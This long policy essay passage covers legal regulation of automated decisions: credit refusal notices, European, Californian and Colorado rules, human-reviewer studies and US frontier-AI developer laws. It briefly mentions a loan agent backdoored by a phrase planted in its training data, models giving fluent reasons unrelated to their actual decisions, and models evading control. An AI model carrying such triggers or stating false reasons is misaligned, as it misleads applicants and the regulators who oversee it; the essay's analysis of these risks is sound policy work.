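The leading recent case came from a state. On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) lists allegations of several kinds:

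- Earnest sent inaccurate adverse action notices, which kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness.
- It used the average default rate of borrowers from an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.
- It automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.
- It trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and did not test them for disparate impact.

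The student lender Earnest had used a three-stage algorithmic process since 2014, with "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). In the settlement, Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, write policies for responsible use of AI, set up a governance structure, and report regularly to the attorney general. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) notes that the agreement took the place of a court order, so no judge ruled on the allegations.

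Only the allegation about notices follows from the duty to give reasons. The state could make the other allegations because its consumer protection and fair lending laws cover more than individual decisions, and most of the settlement's terms regulate how Earnest runs its business. Even if Earnest had accurately told a graduate that it refused them because of their college's default rate, the graduate would not have known that using this rate hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more.

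### What one notice leaves out

Suppose a lender refuses 120 of 1,000 white applicants and 240 of 1,000 Black applicants, and tells all 360 that the reason was their payment record. Every letter may be accurate, but no recipient can see that the lender refused Black applicants twice as often. That pattern is visible only when the decisions are compared, and for home loans a separate law requires lenders to report them. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 figures for one common type of mortgage, on which lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Such figures do not prove discrimination, but regulators can use them to decide where to investigate. Credit cards and personal loans have no comparable public data.

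A true reason can also be of little use to the applicant. A lender need not disclose its cut-off, the points lost, or how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. In the scorecard example, an applicant who responded to "recent applications for credit" by making none for a year might gain 15 points, reach 575, and still be refused.

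*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this problem in public benefits and computer access rules rather than credit. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets over the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either is enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explains that the assets are over the limit. The family reduces them, reapplies, and is refused again because of the home. In six of the seven sets of rules studied, when several reasons applied, naming one correct reason almost never gave the applicant a way to succeed.

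Regulation B partly protects applicants from being misled, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason for its decision. But a lender that lists only four reasons will still mislead an applicant who has five separate problems.

People who never apply receive no reasons, even if a bank's website or chatbot discouraged them, because there is no decision to explain. The 2026 rule narrowed the separate protection against discouragement. An applicant who withdraws also gets no notice. ECOA does not require notice to an applicant who asks for a loan at 8% and accepts a counteroffer at 14%, although the FCRA may require a different notice about the price.

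### When a language model writes the reasons

In the loan case, only the bank owes the refused applicant an explanation, even though the agent's behaviour comes mostly from the software firm and the model company. The bank therefore has to make sure, through its contract or its own tests, that it can find out why the agent recommended refusal.

The official interpretation does not say how to choose the reasons for a language model, which is neither a points-based scoring system nor a person reviewing a file. By analogy with the rules for mixed systems, if the loan officer follows whatever the agent recommends, the letter should give the agent's reasons. If the officer reviews the file independently after an unclear recommendation, the letter should probably draw on both the agent's reasons and the officer's. But an agent can produce a fluent reason that had nothing to do with its recommendation.

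The risk is smaller if a conventional model makes the decision and a language model only puts the result into words. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on this task. Each received the three most important SHAP values for a refused applicant and had to write an explanation. On German credit data, the models stated correctly whether a factor had helped or hurt the applicant this often:

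| Language model | Direction correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% |

Most errors were "plausible falsehoods". The models usually took a factor that had helped the applicant, such as having no checking account in this dataset, and presented it as a reason for refusal because it sounded like one. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account first whatever the data showed, so it identified the top factor correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women. The two most accurate models showed no such gap in accuracy between groups. Models released since then probably make fewer errors, but a bank that picks a small model to save money may not get that benefit. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), a very small model described three of the four factors it was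 given as raising an applicant's risk when they had lowered it.

The results are worse when the language model also makes the decision. Agarwal and colleagues gave four small open models real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, and prompted each model to approve or deny them and choose from nine standard reasons. The finance-trained model often gave credit history as a reason, although the applications contained no credit information. It did so more often when the researchers moved the same applicant from a mostly white neighbourhood to one with more minority residents. In Georgia, for example, the rate was 46% for mostly white neighbourhoods and 53% for Black neighbourhoods.

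Agarwal and colleagues also found that the models' reasons matched those of the original lenders poorly. Telling the models to be fair made them more likely to give the vague reason "Other" for the minority neighbourhood, which probably would not satisfy Regulation B. The models were much weaker than those a bank would probably use, and they lacked facts that an underwriter would have, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the study shows that a model can give a specific reason without having evidence for it, and that an applicant reading the letter could not tell.

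The bank can check a stated reason by running the agent again with that fact changed. If the agent gives irregular income as the reason but still refuses the same applicant with a steady salary, the income was not decisive, unless another problem was enough to cause refusal by itself. Testing six such changes 20 times each would take 120 runs per refusal, which is affordable for a mortgage but perhaps not for a small loan.

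A safer design is to have the agent read the payslips and extract the figures, then use an ordinary scorecard to make the decision. The bank can calculate the reasons exactly from the points, and an examiner can repeat the calculation. Arunkumar V likewise recommends building explanations from the decision rule itself. The bank loses some of the agent's flexibility, such as its ability to weigh an unusual letter from an employer, but it knows why it refused an applicant. Regulation B doesn't mention language models, but it gives the bank a strong reason to prefer this design.

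The duty to give reasons does not cover wrongful approvals. If a phrase planted in the training data makes the loan agent approve applications, the bank takes no adverse action and so sends no notice. It may learn of the flaw only when the borrowers stop paying.

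## Automated decisions in general law

Several newer laws extend the regulation of individual decisions beyond credit, to work, housing, insurance and health care. Unlike the American credit rules, they apply only if a machine played some minimum part in the decision, probably because a duty to explain every rejection would cover every shop that rejects an applicant for a cashier's job. The reach of these laws therefore depends on how lawmakers define that minimum.

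The credit model also fits some of these fields better than others. A lender compares each applicant with a cut-off, but an employer compares applicants with one another. Suppose a tool scores candidates out of 100, the employer interviews the top 50, and the 50th scores 85. A candidate who scores 82 is not interviewed, though the same score might have been enough a month later against weaker applicants. The employer can truthfully name the candidate's weakest factors, but the candidate was rejected because 50 others scored higher.

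In housing and insurance, the harm is often a higher price. Colorado's draft rules give the example of a landlord who asks one tenant for two months' rent as a deposit when others pay one. The tenant gets the flat and may never learn what the neighbours paid, so the protection depends on the landlord comparing its tenants' deposits and noticing the difference.

### Europe: decisions based "solely" on automated processing

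Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This comes close to a ban, since an organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The article applies whether or not AI is involved, so it also covers decisions a program makes by applying a fixed rule unaided.

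Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision is still "solely" automated if a company just pays someone to click "confirm". A person's involvement counts only if that person considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the outcome. An Amsterdam appeal court reasoned similarly in a 2023 case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

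The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's scope further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall only on the bank, which did not have the information the bureau held.

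The ruling moved the duty to the credit bureau, which knew how the score was calculated. It also weakened the word "solely", because the score would count as a decision even if a bank employee was involved in the refusal. It is unclear how far the ruling extends beyond credit bureaus. SCHUFA scores people for its own purposes and sells the results. A company that runs a hiring tool on an employer's instructions has a different legal role, and the employer would probably remain responsible for the decision.

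In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet applied to her data. A formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to an authority or court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

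This kind of explanation could tell the applicant in the earlier scorecard example that paying down card balances would have been enough for approval. The American list of principal reasons might leave that out.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, in a bill separate from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026. The new text would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and the contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision. That would make automation easier to justify, but the article would still cover only solely automated decisions. No amendment to the article appears to have taken effect by early December 2026.

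Article 86 of the AI Act creates a broader right for the uses on the Act's high-risk list. A person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a significant adverse decision based on its output, even if a human made the decision. This fits the Commission's view that a human reviewer does not change a system's class. The right will matter from December 2027, when the rules for those systems start to apply.

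### California: technology that replaces a person

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules with Colorado's act, which takes effect the same day. California's rules cover a technology only if it replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

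For human involvement to exist, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it.
- The reviewer analyses the output together with any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a reviewer meets all three requirements, the rules do not apply to the decision, however often the reviewer agrees with the machine. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by supplying a key factor, but the regulator dropped this in 2025 after businesses objected strongly.

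Where the rules do apply, they require more than a letter of reasons. The business must tell people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it processed their information, and let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules make an exception for hiring and admissions tools that only assess ability to perform, provided that the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate, and many employers will claim it.

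The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or public benefits. They bind only businesses above the thresholds in the state's privacy act, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. That act also exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules would add little for the refused borrower in the loan case.

### Colorado: from programmes to notices

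Colorado has tried two units of regulation in two years. According to Byte Back (2026), its 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States to require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Deployers needed a risk management programme, had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system at least once a year, and had to tell the attorney general if they discovered discrimination.

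A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a system only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it to count as a substantial factor. The classification depended on the decision, but most of the resulting duties concerned the system and the organisation. An employer would have had to test its hiring tool for bias even if no applicant ever complained.

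These duties never took effect. The legislature postponed them from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026), the new law omits the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Most of the duties that remain are ones the employer owes the individual.

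The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The deployer must give notice that it uses automated decision-making technology, but a prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data and for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be suitably trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the machine's output.

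People can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores, and the deployer must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejected 900 applicants might argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable.

The statute does not itself require reasons, but the attorney general's proposals in Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would. A deployer would have to state the principal reasons specifically, for example "credit score and length of employment" rather than "internal standards". If it relied on an inference, such as a guess at someone's social class from their address and past jobs, it would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. It would also have to disclose any score it relied on. That goes further than Regulation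 B. A lender's federal notice can also comply with Colorado law, but only if it contains what Colorado requires.

The act names insurance and health care among its seven fields but exempts most of both. Insurers subject to the state's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as complying. Most health-care providers and health insurers owe patients only a general notice that they use advanced technologies, plus some disclosures about eligibility for financial assistance. Medical devices under federal oversight are exempt. Employment decisions by insurers and hospitals remain covered, so a nurse rejected for a job by a hospital's software has rights that a patient ranked for treatment by its software mostly lacks.

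Dropping the impact assessments has a drawback, because notices to individuals cannot show a pattern across groups, as in the lending example. The new act leaves discrimination law in place and makes it somewhat easier to use. It divides fault between developer and deployer according to their share of the blame and generally voids contracts that shift one party's liability for discrimination to the other. It also requires both to keep records for at least three years, though nobody has to look at them until someone suspects a problem.

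### What "materially influence" means

Colorado's test requires the output to be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and to affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold is much lower than California's. It is higher than the threshold in the 2024 act, under which the output only had to be capable of altering the outcome.

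How much higher depends on the meaning of "trivial". In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of "de minimis" and asked the public to choose between them. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor, which may be the case when independent factors played a significantly larger role.

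Under Standard 1, the hiring tool that escaped New York City's law when the hospital cut its weight to 30% would still count, and it probably would at 10% too. Under Standard 2, the hospital could argue that the interview and written test, which together carried 70% of the weight, played a significantly larger role. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), written for employers, warned that the choice of standard would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools were covered by Colorado's law.

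### General chatbots and summaries

The act excludes some technology, including calculators, spell-checkers, and tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. A summary can still influence its reader. The draft rules define an inference as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion, so a tool that lists a candidate's past jobs is probably excluded, whereas one that writes "limited leadership experience" makes an inference about the candidate.

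General chatbots have their own exclusion, which applies if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. Suppose a recruiter pastes 40 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for marks out of ten. The chatbot's developer has met its side of both conditions and has no duties. The employer's duties depend on whether "a person" in the phrase "intended by a person" includes the recruiter, who plainly intended to use the marks. If it does, the exclusion fails and the employer has to send notices. If it means only the seller, the employer does not have to send them, because the exclusion relies on the policy even though the recruiter broke it.

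The broader reading makes more sense, and consumer groups want the state to confirm something close to it. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), a response to an early consultation in July, accepts that the law need not cover a firm for summarising with ChatGPT. But the groups argue that the law should apply once ChatGPT produces a score or prediction that someone uses in a decision.

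The exclusion can also keep information about a model from reaching the firms that build on it and their customers. Under the draft rules, a firm that builds a hiring product on another company's model must obtain that company's documentation and pass it on to customers. But a model company whose terms forbid such uses may have no duty to write documentation. The software firm then has to explain its product without knowing what went into the model, as it would in the loan case.

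### One rejected applicant under the three tests

Suppose a delivery company receives 1,000 applications for warehouse supervisor jobs. It runs a tool that scores each application and recommends rejecting anyone below 60. One applicant scores 55 and is rejected without an interview. The table shows whether each law would treat the rejection as automated, depending on what happened after the tool scored the application.

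| What happened to the application | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado, Standard 1 | Colorado, Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software sent the rejection itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter saw only the score and confirmed it | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A trained recruiter with authority read the score and the CV, then agreed with the tool | Probably not | No | Probably | Probably not |
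| A recruiter read the CV and recorded a rejection before seeing the score | No | No | No | No |
| The software rejected the applicant for lacking a required licence, whatever the score | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Disputed |

The laws mostly agree about the clear cases. They differ when a trained recruiter reviews everything and reaches the same conclusion as the machine, which is how careful employers describe their own practice. If that description is true, the automated-decision rules in Europe and California do not apply, but under Standard 1 the company would still owe the applicant an explanation.

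People disagree about the licence rule for another reason. A manager wrote it, and the software only applies it. European law covers it because no human took part in the individual decision. The US Chamber of Commerce wants Colorado to confirm that its law does not cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by humans.

The consequences of a "yes" also vary. In Europe the company needs a legal ground for automating the rejection, and fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In California it must give notice and provide explanations on request, and it may have to offer an opt-out or appeal. In Colorado it must give notices and offer a chance of review. A low threshold is easier to defend when the consequences of crossing it are light, which is one reason to accept a wider test in Colorado than in Europe.

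### The dispute over matching outcomes

Neither an applicant nor the attorney general can see what a recruiter was thinking, so both of Colorado's August standards included a presumption. An output was presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding (or it screened what the decision-maker saw), and it was consistent with the outcome. The employer could rebut this with evidence.

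A revised draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption. The Chamber objected on the eve of the public hearing. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argues that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption covers a trained reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool for independent reasons, so the trigger "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Employers would also have less reason to pay for careful review.

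A simple calculation supports the complaint about accuracy. Suppose a recruiter reads all 1,000 applications, sees each score but ignores it, and agrees with the tool 90% of the time. The presumption arises in 900 cases, though the tool changed none of the decisions. If the vendor improves the tool until the two agree 95% of the time, the presumption arises in 950. If the recruiter copies the tool, it arises in all 1,000. How often the outcomes match is therefore barely useful for telling whether a recruiter reviewed the applications independently.

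But the presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and the employer holds nearly all of it. An investigator can read the three facts that trigger the presumption from the employer's records. Only the employer can try to show whether the recruiter would have reached the same view without the score. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove the score's influence one applicant at a time, from files the employer wrote.

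The presumption can also fail to cover decisions that the tool influenced. If the tool scores an applicant 62 and recommends an interview, a recruiter may still reject that applicant because most of the others scored in the 80s. The employer could then argue that no presumption arises because the outcome contradicts the recommendation, even though the score led to the rejection.

The Chamber would remove the matching condition and ask instead whether the reviewer had authority, understood the subject and examined other information independently. These criteria are very close to California's. They would let through a trained recruiter who agrees with the tool, without requiring the employer to prove anything. The October draft would let the same recruiter through once the employer showed that the recruiter met those criteria. Standard 1 would have let through little beyond judgements that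 the recruiter formed without the score or on other decisive grounds.

Financial firms have asked for more specific exemptions. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, says software that sorts cases for human review does not materially influence the decision. That is plausible if the sorting is random or alphabetical. But if the software approves the easy cases and passes on the rest, reviewers know that it would not approve any of the cases they see, which may influence their decisions.

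AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, wanted documented cut-offs, such as a past bankruptcy or a minimum credit score, to rebut the presumption. The October draft accepted consistently applied cut-offs as evidence. But a credit score, unlike a bankruptcy, is itself the output of a model. If a cut-off on a score is enough to show that no machine influenced the decision, Colorado will exempt almost the same arrangement that the EU's court treated as an automated decision in the SCHUFA case.

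Consumer groups fear that deployers will use these provisions to avoid responsibility. In July, they argued that a decision should not be exempt because a human acts as a final "rubber stamp". According to EPIC, its lawyer Kara Williams told the October hearing that many of the draft rules still contain loopholes. The groups and the Chamber disagree mainly about what a typical reviewer does, and there is experimental evidence on this.

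### Whether reviewers follow the machine

In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations from a simulated AI. The CVs were of comparable quality, and names and group memberships signalled the candidates' race. When participants had no AI, or one without racial preferences, they chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. Some followed it even when they thought its advice was poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants choose candidates who went against common stereotypes 13% more often.

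These participants had the CVs in front of them and were free to disagree with the tool. If recruiters behaved the same way, they could satisfy most of California's test for human involvement, and an employer in Colorado could use similar facts to rebut the presumption. Applicants of the disfavoured race would then receive no notice of a decision that the tool had in practice made.

The study is weaker evidence about actual recruiters. The participants had no stake in whom they hired, and 90% is the top of the range. More importantly, the candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendation seemed harmless, and a person may reasonably use any available tie-breaker to choose between equals. A recruiter who sees a strong candidate with a low score has a reason to object.

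Radiologists have such reasons, but they still follow bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Expertise helped a good deal, which supports the requirement in Standard 2 that reviewers understand the subject. But even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, though they had authority, training and the original images.

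Other experiments point the other way. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert giving the same advice. In one study, participants followed advice more when it matched stereotypes about a group, but the civil servants did not. The researchers ran the civil servant study soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly flagged families for benefit fraud, which may have made officials wary.

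Overruling an automated recommendation does not always improve the decision either. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied companies that gave managers test-based recommendations on applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overruled the recommendations hired workers who left sooner. An employer might therefore have good reason to want its recruiters to follow a sound tool. If they do, few of the tool's errors will be corrected before they affect applicants, which is a reason to tell applicants about the tool.

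The experiments suggest that a reviewer's presence is weak evidence of how much the machine contributed. Reviewers need authority and access to the file to judge independently, but these are not enough. Tests that require only these conditions, as California's largely does, will exempt many decisions in which the human changed almost nothing.

Cost also encourages cursory review. Suppose the delivery company's tool recommends rejecting 900 of the 1,000 applicants. Reading those files for two minutes each takes 30 hours, while confirming the rejections at ten seconds each takes two and a half. Either way, the employer could record on the same form that a trained person with authority reviewed the application. An investigator could use the system's time stamps to tell a careful review from a quick confirmation, if the employer keeps them. Colorado requires the records "reasonably necessary"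 to show compliance, and its final rules could specify that these include the time spent on each file and the rate at which reviewers overrule the tool.

A low rate of overruling proves little by itself, for the reason the Chamber gives. A better check would be to slip in some applications with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the reviewers catch. Catching 18 of 20 would give the company good evidence of independent judgement, while catching only three would mean that the score determines the decisions. This would measure the score's effect on decisions directly, with far less work than reading every file twice.

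### Enforcement and the final rules

Colorado had apparently not published final rules by early December 2026, though the act directs the attorney general to adopt them by 1 January. At the October hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants at least twelve months after publication. The department has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this offer would not bind it.

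xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, a month before its repeal. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because of the lawsuit. The duties that xAI challenged no longer exist and the new ones have not taken effect, so the suspension will matter only if it extends to the new act and lasts into 2027.

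Even without the lawsuit, enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a correctable violation, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Applicants get no new right to sue, unlike refused borrowers under federal credit law. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

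## Regulating the company that develops the models

An AI developer could cause some harms that involve no customer, product or decision about anyone. For example, if a foreign government stole the method behind a laboratory's next model, neither a refused applicant's right to an explanation nor a test of the laboratory's current models would help. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who object to both compute thresholds and rules on use, conclude that laws on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it. They would keep some rules on models and uses, but in a smaller role.

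### The argument for the company as the unit

Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Some serious risks of frontier AI do not lie in any single model.
2. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.
3. American law already regulates firms this way where products change quickly, above all in finance.
4. A high threshold leaves start-ups alone and lets regulators concentrate on a handful of firms.

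Some risks lie outside any model. For example, someone could steal a developer's algorithm, an employee could sabotage its safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish a safeguard against such sabotage. If a developer uses a model only internally, for example to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the developer's other systems and staff. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is a capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weaker model that has it.

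These examples are convincing evidence of what a law should require, but weaker evidence of what should trigger it, because a law can identify a company by the model it develops and then regulate everything the company does. The case for using the company as the trigger therefore depends more on the claim that companies change slowly.

That claim matters most when a developer alters a model. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", which led the EU to its one-third test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in anything they are training, storing or using. Developers would also report any major decision likely to add substantial ability or risk, whether they called it a release, an update or a new product.

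The list of frontier companies changes. xAI started in 2023 and released Grok-3 less than two years later, while Inflection lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. But Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such firms in the United States, few enough that an official could keep track of them by reading the news.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think large AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, since people keep finding new ways to attack a widely used system and its safety depends on constant monitoring. A bank provides services continuously, and a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so drug law starts from the individual product.

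Banking also shows that lawmakers can set a threshold for companies in the wrong place even when the companies are easy to identify and measure. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which the strictest federal supervision applies automatically from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It collapsed the following March, and the government had to guarantee all its deposits.

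### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for their trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on models trained on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of doing a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. A retailer that spends $2 billion on software for ranking adverts would not be covered. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

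Spending has some advantages as a trigger. A company knows its budget before it trains anything, auditors can check the accounts afterwards, and a developer that cuts its research to avoid the law will probably fall behind its competitors. A spending trigger also captures gains from reinforcement learning, better data and automated research, all of which cost money even when they add little compute to the final training run.

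Spending can also be counted in more than one way. Suppose a company buys $4 billion of chips and uses half their capacity for covered research. If the law counts purchases, the company spent $2 billion that year and is covered. If the law spreads the cost over a five-year life, as accountants would, the company spent $400 million a year and is not covered. A statute could specify the method in one sentence, and accounting rules change much more slowly than training methods do.

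A fixed spending threshold also covers more firms over time. If a company's spending, now $300 million a year, grew as fast as OpenAI's spending on research compute did in 2025, it would pass $1 billion in about two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers would have to update the threshold, but expect them to do so much less often than they would for a compute threshold.

### California: a model trigger with duties on the company

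The three American states with frontier laws all use a mixture. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses its threshold of 10^26 operations to select developers and its $500 million revenue test to select those with the heavier duties. The text that AGORA reproduces allows a closer look at what each duty attaches to:

| Duty | Attaches to | Developers bound |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report at release | Each new or substantially modified model | All |
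| Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Each new or substantially modified model | Large only |
| Report critical safety incidents | The model involved | All |
| Make no misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The company | All |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | The company | Large only |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The company | Large only |

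The company-wide duties still concern only "catastrophic risk" from frontier models, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Harm from a model that thieves built with a stolen algorithm might not count, since the model would not be the developer's.

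California sets no minimum standard for the framework. Each large developer decides which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do about them, and the state can then fine the developer for not following its own framework. A developer may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new report, so SB 53 leaves the company to answer the question that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted the law to avoid.

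Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal models from the public reports, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company roughly 15 times as much.

The first yearly review of the act's definitions is due by 1 January 2027, and it could propose a different kind of test as well as a new number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised lawmakers to be ready to replace a metric when updating its value is not enough.

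### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a trigger closer to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. As Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, it covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The clause on distilled models that cost more than $5 million therefore applied only to developers that had also spent over $100 million. Under the two tests as JD Supra describes them, a small firm that distilled a dangerous model for $6 million would have met the $5 million test but not the $100 million one.

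Hochul thought the act was too vague and signed it on condition that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced both tests with California's, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The amended law adds requirements to those it copies from California. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about itself. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. Large developers also share the cost of the office that supervises them, which should help it avoid the staffing problem that the EU's AI Office has. The office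 is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers and can write further rules for developers.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a law with the same two triggers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
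| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Statement of ownership | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Large developers pay for supervision | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

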